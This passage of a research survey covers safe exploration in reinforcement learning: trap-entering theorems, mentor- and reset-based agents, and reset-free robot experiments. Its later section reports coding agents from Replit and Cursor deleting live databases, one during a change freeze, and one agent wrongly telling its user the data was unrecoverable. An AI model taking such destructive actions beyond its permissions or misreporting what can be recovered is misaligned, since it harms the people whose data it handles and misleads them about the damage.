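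An optimist takes the risky action for any q above zero. A posterior sampler takes it in any episode for which it draws the Garden, which happens with probability q per episode. At q = 0.01, the chance that it has taken the action within 100 episodes is about 63%. An agent that explores at random also takes it eventually, even if it explores less over time. For example, if it picks one of the two actions at random with probability 1/k at step k and otherwise takes the safe action, the chance that it is still at Home after t steps is about 1/√(πt).

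A Bayesian agent maximises expected discounted reward. The risky action is worth qγ/(1 − γ) and the safe action is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so the agent takes the risk only if q is above 0.5/γ, which is about 0.505 for γ = 0.99. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst outcome consistent with the data, so it stays at Home for any q below 1.

The table shows the chance that each agent has taken the risky action within 10,000 steps, divided into 100 episodes of 100 steps.

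| Rule | When it takes the risky action | q = 0.01 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | at once, for any q above 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Posterior sampling | with probability q per episode | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Random exploration at rate 1/t | sooner or later | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Bayesian maximisation | at once, if q is above 0.505 | 0% | 100% |
| Pessimism | never, unless q is 1 | 0% | 0% |

At q = 0.01, an agent that immediately takes the risky action averages about 10,000 points over a million steps, compared with 500,000 for staying at Home. At q = 0.99, the optimist averages about 990,000 points and the pessimist still gets 500,000.

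The comparison changes if the agent can escape from Pit. With *e* = 0.001, a trip into Pit loses the agent about 500 points, while finding Garden gains it about 500,000 over a million steps. A Bayesian who maximises total reward over the run then takes the risk whenever q is above about one in a thousand, or about one in a million if the run lasts a billion steps. So in a communicating environment, the optimist and the Bayesian agree more as the run gets longer. With *e* = 0, the Bayesian's threshold stays near one half however long the run is, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain.

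Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This raises the question of whether an agent with a better exploration rule could learn everything it needs to and still survive.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that no rule can do this for a broad class of goals. The next observation and reward may depend on the agent's entire history of actions, observations and rewards, not just the current state and action as in an MDP, as long as a computer program could calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment never resets.

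Let V*(h) be the best discounted value available after history h, and V(h) the value of what the agent will actually do. Both are scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap over time goes to zero. These definitions come from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter. As with the PAC-MDP criterion, the comparison starts from wherever the agent is now, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal.

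The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. With probability 1, the agent's value must not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive nearly the maximum on almost every step that contributes much to its value.

An event is accessible infinitely often if a situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and some fixed behaviour, carried out for a fixed number of steps in that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1.

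If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because they think an advanced agent in the real world can hardly lose the ability to destroy itself without losing most of its other abilities. A patient in a psychiatric hospital, for example, may not even be allowed a pen.

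The proof is easiest to follow at Home with *e* = 0, where the best possible value is 0.5 and so No Heaven holds. Suppose the agent never takes the risky action. A second environment is identical until the agent first takes that action, and then gives a reward of 1 on every step after that. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it also stays at Home in the second one, where its value stays at 0.5 when it could have had nearly 1. The second environment is computable, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

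The same argument works for any computable behaviour in any recurring situation, however many times the agent has already tried it. If the agent has jumped off a cliff 999 times and survived, there is a computable environment in which the thousandth jump leads to permanent bliss. The agent must therefore try every such behaviour infinitely often. If a behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000.

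The version for weakly optimal agents is almost the same, but it covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't believe it or test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out all the time.

### What the assumption does in the proof

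If playing safe at Home gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, no other environment could offer anything better, and the agent could stay there forever without violating either definition. No Heaven excludes this case, which is narrow because even at a reward of 0.99, the gap of 0.01 is enough for the proof.

Designers could try to create the exception deliberately by giving an agent nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent able to recognise this could stop exploring, which would in effect freeze its policy. But the agents that people have proved asymptotically optimal would keep exploring. One uses posterior sampling over longer and longer periods, and two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from it. Cohen and colleagues say all three try everything whether or not the environment contains a heaven.

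The theorem depends much more on the words "every computable environment", which require the agent to allow for the heaven behind the risky action even though it has no evidence for it. If someone reliably told the agent that the risky action was worth at most 0.4, it could be optimal in all the remaining environments without leaving Home. The theorem therefore leaves open safe learning by agents with prior knowledge, but rules out combining safety with a guarantee that holds whatever the environment is.

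"Incapacitated" also covers more than the word suggests. In the two rooms with stay and cross, nothing can destroy the agent, so the theorem holds even though the agent loses nothing. Or suppose some behaviour gets safer with practice, so that the nth attempt is fatal with probability 1/n², starting from the second. An agent that keeps trying has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Destruction doesn't count as accessible here because its probability eventually falls below any fixed ε, but it would be odd to call the survivor incapacitated. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent lasts, so its destruction could come long after anyone has stopped using it.

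### Agents that stop exploring or abstain

One reply is to give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable and illustrate it with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions.

An agent chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to the reward of 1 being available from the beginning. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give 1 drops to 1/103. Another attempt would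 then be worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again. If the reward of 1 starts at step 101, the agent misses it forever, although one more attempt would have meant giving up a reward of just 0.5.

Nothing in this example is dangerous. The agent stops because its prior makes success unlikely, and it would continue under a different prior. The same agent at Home with q = 0.6 would take the risky action and have a 40% chance of ending in Pit. Maximising expected reward keeps an agent out of traps only to the extent that its prior already makes them likely.

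Liaw and Plaut instead keep the goal of sublinear regret and let the agent abstain. On each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a pre-trained policy. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The model has no states, so an enormous loss takes the place of a trap.

The agent knows that committing gives a positive reward at one input, the origin, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the reward at the origin is 0.5 and L = 1, then committing at a distance of 0.3 gives at least 0.2, while committing at a distance of 10 could lose up to 9.5. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that committing does harm. The region grows with the planned length of the run, because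 a longer run can make up for a larger mistake.

If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this agent has sublinear regret without a mentor. The regret bound gets worse as the agent receives inputs far from the origin more often, and it depends exponentially on the dimension of the input space.

They also prove that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function. But caution isn't always enough. Suppose the run has T rounds and every input is at distance T from the origin. If L = 1 and T is a million, one wrong commitment can lose 999,999 points, and never committing can forgo a million. As with the two doors, no agent can have sublinear regret in both cases.

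### Asking someone who knows

The other main reply is to add an adviser who already knows which actions are dangerous. In Kosoy's model, the agent can delegate any step to such an adviser, who then acts in its place. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that destroys long-run value; and
- it takes an optimal action with a probability above some ε.

The second condition is weak. If no action is dangerous, an adviser who acts at random can meet it, so an agent that always delegated could do very badly.

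The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. The agent explores by posterior sampling, but it takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

In the Garden example, suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the door leads to Pit, the adviser never opens it. If it leads to Garden, the adviser opens it with probability 0.1 each time. The agent never takes the risky action itself while it considers Pit possible. When it samples the Garden hypothesis, it delegates to the adviser. If the adviser goes through the door, the agent ends up in Garden. If the adviser leaves the door closed 44 times, the probability of Garden drops below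 a threshold of η = 0.01, and the agent stays at Home from then on. When the door does lead to Garden, the agent has about a 1% chance of missing it this way.

If α = 1 − γ, the agent looks about 1/α steps ahead. Kosoy proves that total discounted regret is of order α^(−3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4). For an agent that looks 100 million steps ahead, this gives 100 delegations and a regret of a million points, before multiplying by constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this regret compares the agent with the best policy from the original starting state, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

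The guarantee still allows a small chance of disaster. If the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, it has a probability of up to η × N of discarding the true one, and that may have been the only hypothesis that ruled out a fatal action. The agent must also start with a complete list of possible environments.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which considers every computable environment instead of the finite list. It leaves exploration to a mentor, and the probability that it defers at any step depends on how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and this probability goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point. The comparison again starts from the agent's current history, so falling into a trap before then doesn't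 count against the agent.

Mentee can still enter a fatal state because only its exploration is as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could destroy itself while exploiting a wrong belief.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps. It did better than the mentor, and better than the posterior sampler, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into a trap.

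### How many questions are enough

An agent in the real world rarely sees the same situation twice, so it must decide when an answer it got in one situation applies to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that following a mentor's advice from a nearby situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Each payoff in the model is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. It never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

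They first show that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps has a worst-case chance of catastrophe that approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents possible situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never gets an answer for at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds a fatal risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000.

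The problem becomes easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm then follows a standard learning method in familiar situations. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take.

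If the situation space has n dimensions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe after T steps is lower than the mentor's by at most order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The agent asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. For n = 1 and a million steps, this gives an extra risk of about 1% and 100,000 questions, but the omitted logarithm is about 14, so the real guarantee is much weaker.

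*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward in multichain MDPs, with the regret bound given earlier. It measures regret against the mentor, who may be suboptimal, and the agent and mentor each follow their own path from the same starting state. The agent asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions, which for n = 1 is about 32,000 in a million steps.

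The same example shows why the risk stays small. If we ignore constants and logarithms, 32,000 questions are enough to limit the agent to about 32 wrong actions in the whole run. It takes these wrong actions only within 0.001 of an earlier answer, so each adds a risk of at most about 0.001, and together they add at most about 0.03. In ten dimensions, the agent would have to ask on more than half of its steps.

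Kosoy's agent asks far fewer questions because it only has to distinguish between a finite number of hypotheses. The paper on irreversible dynamics describes a finite state space as an important limitation of the earlier guarantees, since an agent could eventually ask about every state.

### Help after the fall

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) use a different kind of help, a person who resets the environment. Their agent, PAINT, may enter a state it can't leave, such as one in which a robot arm has knocked an object off the table. It must then detect that it is stuck and ask for a reset.

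At each reset, the person also says which of the visited states were reversible. This takes few answers, because every state before a reversible one is reversible and every state after an irreversible one is irreversible. The agent asks about the middle of the path, then about the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A path of 100,000 steps requires about 17 answers. The agent uses these answers to train a neural network to predict whether a state is reversible. It asks for a reset when the prediction falls below 0.5, and it gives irreversible states a lower value than it could get anywhere else.

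Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation. In two object-handling tasks, it needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. This was up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods needed. It used about 1,000 and 2,100 labels in these tasks. In a maze with trenches, it used 3,260 labels for 200,000 visited states. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

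Their theorem bounds the learned policy's loss in value but does not bound the number of resets. If the network's predictions are off by at most δ in every state, the policy's value is at most about 2δ/(1 − γ)² below the optimum, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a small penalty. With γ = 0.99, this bound is uninformative unless δ is below 0.005. In the maze, the trained network marked everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily leave. This mistake helped because it kept the agent from wandering.

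The resets make this environment communicating, much like Fiechter's reset button, except that the agent has to know when to press it. A reset works when a mug is on the floor, but it wouldn't work after a crash that destroys the robot.

| Work | What the helper does | How well the agent does | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | avoids every trap and sometimes acts optimally | regret of order α^(−3/4) | of order α^(−1/4) |
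| Cohen and colleagues | explores in the agent's place | at least as well as the mentor in the long run | probability goes to zero, with no proven rate |
| Plaut and colleagues | shows its own action | extra risk of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) | of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | shows its own action | regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
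| Xie and colleagues | resets the environment and labels states | success in simulated tasks | measured: 80 to 750 resets in the three larger tasks |

In all the methods except PAINT, the helper shows the agent what to do and doesn't have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues explain that this matters because a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply for being complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger when the agent begins it. If a mentor could recognise every risky action as it came up, it would be better to let the agent explore and have the mentor block those actions.

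## Do deployed agents act in an environment they can recover from (2021 to 2026)

An agent can recover from its mistakes if a person resets the environment, but the recovery may be slow. For an agent that works in a home, a warehouse or a company's computer systems, a regret bound is useful only if the diameter is finite and small compared with the time the agent will spend there. The second condition is easy to overlook and often harder to meet.

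### A mistake that takes a month to repair

Suppose an agent takes one step per second and needs a month to recover from its worst mistake, so the diameter D is about 2.6 million steps. Suppose there are also S = 10,000 states with A = 10 actions in each. The best regret bounds over T steps are of order √(DSAT). Even without constants and logarithms, these bounds fall below T only after D × S × A = 2.6 × 10¹¹ steps, or about 8,200 years.

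A simple count gives the same figure. The environment has 100,000 state-action pairs, so an agent that had to make a month-long mistake to learn about each one would need 100,000 months.

A better algorithm can't remove the problem in the worst case. The lower bound of Zamir and colleagues implies that, for every algorithm, there is some environment within these limits where it loses on average at least a quarter of a point per step for about the first 250 years. UCRL2's bound becomes informative only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ years, more than a billion times the age of the universe.

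These bounds are therefore as uninformative for an agent that works for ten years as they would be if the month-long mistake were permanent. But the agent's actual prospects are much better, because a month is less than 1% of ten years and the agent can still do well after a few such mistakes.

The table shows how long D × S × A steps would take under other assumptions, always with 10 actions per state.

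| States | Length of a step | Time to recover | D × S × A steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 second | 1 month | 8,200 years |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 1 month | 8,200 years |
| 100 | 1 second | 1 month | 82 years |
| 10,000 | 1 second | 2 days | 550 years |
| 10,000 | 1 second | 30 minutes | 5.7 years |
| 100 | 1 second | 30 minutes | 3 weeks |
| any number | any length | never | infinite |

Longer steps alone don't help enough. With one step per hour, the diameter drops to 720 steps, but each step takes 3,600 times as long. UCRL2's bound improves because it depends on the square of the diameter, but the bound still requires about 3 × 10¹⁵ years. Longer steps would help more if they also reduced the number of states in which the agent has to decide. However, they give a bad action more time to do damage before the agent can correct it.

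An agent that can tell which situations are alike can treat them as one state, so it may need to learn about only 100 states instead of 10,000. But it has to group them correctly, and two situations can look the same even though a mistake is easy to repair in one and permanent in the other.

Recovery time matters just as much, and people disagree most about how quickly, if at all, real environments allow an agent to recover.

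### How close the world is to communicating

Sukhija and colleagues, whose algorithm NEORL learns without resets, are optimistic. They don't consider their bounded-energy assumption restrictive for engineered systems, because motors have physical limits and even a bad policy can put only so much energy into a machine. They prove that if the inputs are bounded, the dynamics are smooth enough and a single policy satisfies the energy condition, then every other policy does too, so the designer needs to find only one stabilising controller.

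The case for this view is even stronger in software, because backups, undo commands and restarts can return a system to an exact earlier state, and people can repair much of the remaining damage.

However, a machine can have low energy and still be broken. A robot with a broken arm may lie still near the centre of its range, but the equations that described it before the accident no longer apply. Xie and colleagues argue that most realistic learning environments have states from which the agent can't recover on its own. This is compatible with the optimistic view if someone is there to help, so part of the disagreement is about whether that person counts as part of the environment.

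*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* has an example in which the best policy depends on whether the agent can recover. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but it leads through a crowd where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes direct earns an average of only about 8,900 points before someone destroys it. After about 1,900 steps, the safe route has the higher expected total, and its lead keeps growing.

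If the company can replace a destroyed robot immediately, destruction is only an expense for the company, even though it is still a trap for the robot. The direct route then earns more in the long run as long as a new robot costs less than about 4,900 points.

Financial losses can be hard to reverse even when no single state is final. In another example from the same paper, an agent starts with 100 and bets its entire wealth on each toss of a fair coin. A win increases its wealth by 50% and a loss reduces it by 40%, so its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 wins and 50 losses it has about 0.5 left. If it then bets only a quarter of its wealth each round, which gives the fastest typical growth, it still needs about 850 rounds with equal numbers of wins and losses to get back to 100. The first 100 rounds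 have therefore put it in a near-trap.

Some social harms can't be reversed, even slowly. An agent that has published someone's medical records can delete the page, but it can't make the people who read it forget. In a model of the environment that contains only the web page, deleting the page is a full recovery. An MDP can therefore be communicating only because its designer left out the part of the world where the damage is permanent.

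Researchers have not agreed on a way to measure how far an environment is from ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* lists finding such a measure as an open problem, along with determining how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are. For now, the evidence comes from experiments on robots that learn with few or no resets, and from accidents with software agents.

### Robots that practise without resets

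Reinforcement-learning experiments typically reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the agent returns to the start within that time whatever it does. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of rarer resets. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep-learning algorithm, to control a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets. Performance got much worse as resets became less frequent.

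The cheetah runs on an endless plane and can always keep practising, so its problem wasn't an inability to recover. Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to the way the algorithm estimates values. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, which makes the estimates unstable over a long unbroken run. When they treated every 1,000th step as if it were the last, the cheetah learned well again. The same change didn't help the fish, which has to reach a target and, without a reset, must undo its success before it can try again.

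They also built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks in which the environment is reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives the final scores for the three tasks with a maximum score of 1.

| Training method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy that undoes the task | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
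| Second policy that seeks new states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum of starting states | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A robot that practises closing a door has to open it again, and a second policy can learn to do this. This approach failed completely on the peg task because the peg got stuck around the goal, while the agent with frequent resets learned to insert it every time. Xie and colleagues note that research on learning without resets generally assumes that the environment is fully reversible. If that is true of the peg task, a way back existed and the agents didn't find it in time.

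Rare resets also made the policy less sensitive to its starting position. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions, the score of the policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37%, while the score of the one trained with a curriculum and rare resets fell by 2%. Agents that were rarely reset had wandered further, so they had practised in more of the places where they might later end up.

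EARL still resets its robots occasionally, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that this leaves open how they would learn without resets. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) came closer to that setting in *You Only Live Once*. Their agent first practises one version of a task, then has a single attempt of up to 200,000 steps at a changed version. For example, a strong wind may push it sideways, or a track that used to be clear may have hurdles.

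Chen and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of four tasks. An agent that continued training with SAC succeeded in 19 of the 40 runs. With an added novelty bonus from random network distillation, it succeeded in only 15. Their method, QWALE, succeeded in 35. It gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that resemble those in its earlier experience, especially those from which it did well. In the task with wind, the ordinary SAC agent drifted into unfamiliar states and reached its goal in one run out of ten, while QWALE did so in eight.

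In these tasks, an agent with one life did better when it tried to return to familiar states than when it looked for new ones. But the experiments include no fatal mistakes. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from every state, and they modified the simulated cheetah so that it could, with difficulty, get up after flipping over. Even then, recovery within 200,000 steps was far from certain for most methods.

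### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it.

The agent was wrong that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it, and wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY (2025) that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he would have treated a recoverable state as a trap. The R-max agent in Pit could make the same error after a few unlucky tries, but here the error would have had real consequences for the database's owner.

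Recovery may also be possible only for a limited time. According to Replit's help page *Data recovery*, users can restore a live database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on one paid plan. A user on that plan can easily undo a mistake noticed on the second day, but one noticed on the eighth day may be permanent. An MDP that models this time limit would have to include the age of the mistake in its state. It would then no longer be communicating, even though an attentive user would always recover in time.

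In a second case, in April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The backups were stored on the same volume, so the command deleted them too. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months of data.

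Later reports contradict this. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway's chief executive confirms that his team restored the data from its own backups 30 minutes after getting in touch with PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Thirty minutes, however, is only how long the repair took once the right person knew about the problem. Crane announced the recovery one or two days after the deletion, depending on the account. Using that longer time in the earlier calculation with 10,000 states raises the result from about 6 years to as much as 550. Restoring the database also didn't recover the time people lost while PocketOS's customers were missing reservations and some couldn't find the records of people who had come to pick up their cars.

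*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy in July 2026 and destroyed it. Backups saved only some of the data. The mistake illustrates the danger of grouping similar states. An agent that treats live and test databases alike has fewer states to learn about, but it merges a state where deletion is harmless with one where it may be irreversible.

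People often can't step in while an agent is doing damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted more than 400 files per second. At that speed, recovery depends on copies made beforehand.

In 2026, some agents under test also affected real systems outside the test, so restarting the test didn't undo everything they had done.

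These cases don't show how often such accidents happen, because news outlets report the dramatic ones and nobody counts the sessions in which an agent deletes nothing important. Some reports also leave out whether the data was recovered. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions a developer who lost a live system with two and a half years of records, but doesn't say whether the developer got them back.

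The accidents show that, in ordinary office software, a single command can lead to a state from which recovery takes days or depends on backups the agent doesn't know about. They are not evidence about UCRL2 or optimistic exploration. Most deployed language-model agents learned in training episodes that restart, and they don't run anything like UCRL2 in the field. The Cursor agent was trying to solve a problem with its login details, not to find out what an untried command would do, and a human employee with the same permissions could have made the same mistake.

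The companies did much of the learning. Replit's chief executive told users that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. Railway extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. As with the delivery robots, a mistake that harms one customer can make the system safer for the next, if the damage is limited to that customer.

### Counting the departures that are hard to reverse

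The diameter is a poor measure of such improvements. It stays infinite as long as one permanent mistake remains possible, however many others the designers have made reversible. Kosoy likewise objects that the worst possible mistake determines the whole of any guarantee based on the diameter, the bias span or the mixing time.

Kosoy suggests starting from the optimal trajectory and asking how often the agent could leave it in a way that is impossible or very slow to reverse. Suppose two offices use the same records system, and recovering from an accidental deletion takes a month in both. In the first office, the agent's normal work brings it to the delete command once a year. In the second, the command is an option every time the agent saves a file, which it does 25,000 times a year. Both offices have the same diameter, but the second gives the agent 25,000 times as many opportunities to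 make a mistake that takes a month to reverse.

This way of counting also makes it easier to compare safeguards. With a 48-hour delay before deletion, the agent can still choose the wrong command, but someone can reverse it. Crane proposed that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would make the departure less likely but no easier to repair.

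Kosoy proposes that an agent in such an environment begin with actions it already knows to be safe and use what it learns from them to establish that others are safe. It should be optimistic about an uncertainty when resolving it would do little harm, and pessimistic when resolving it could do a lot. For example, an office agent could try an unfamiliar search command, but would assume that an unfamiliar delete command does harm until it had better information.

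The proposal is a research direction, not a theorem, and it requires some initial knowledge of which actions are safe. Without such structure, even checking whether an agent could learn safely from a given set of initial beliefs is NP-hard.
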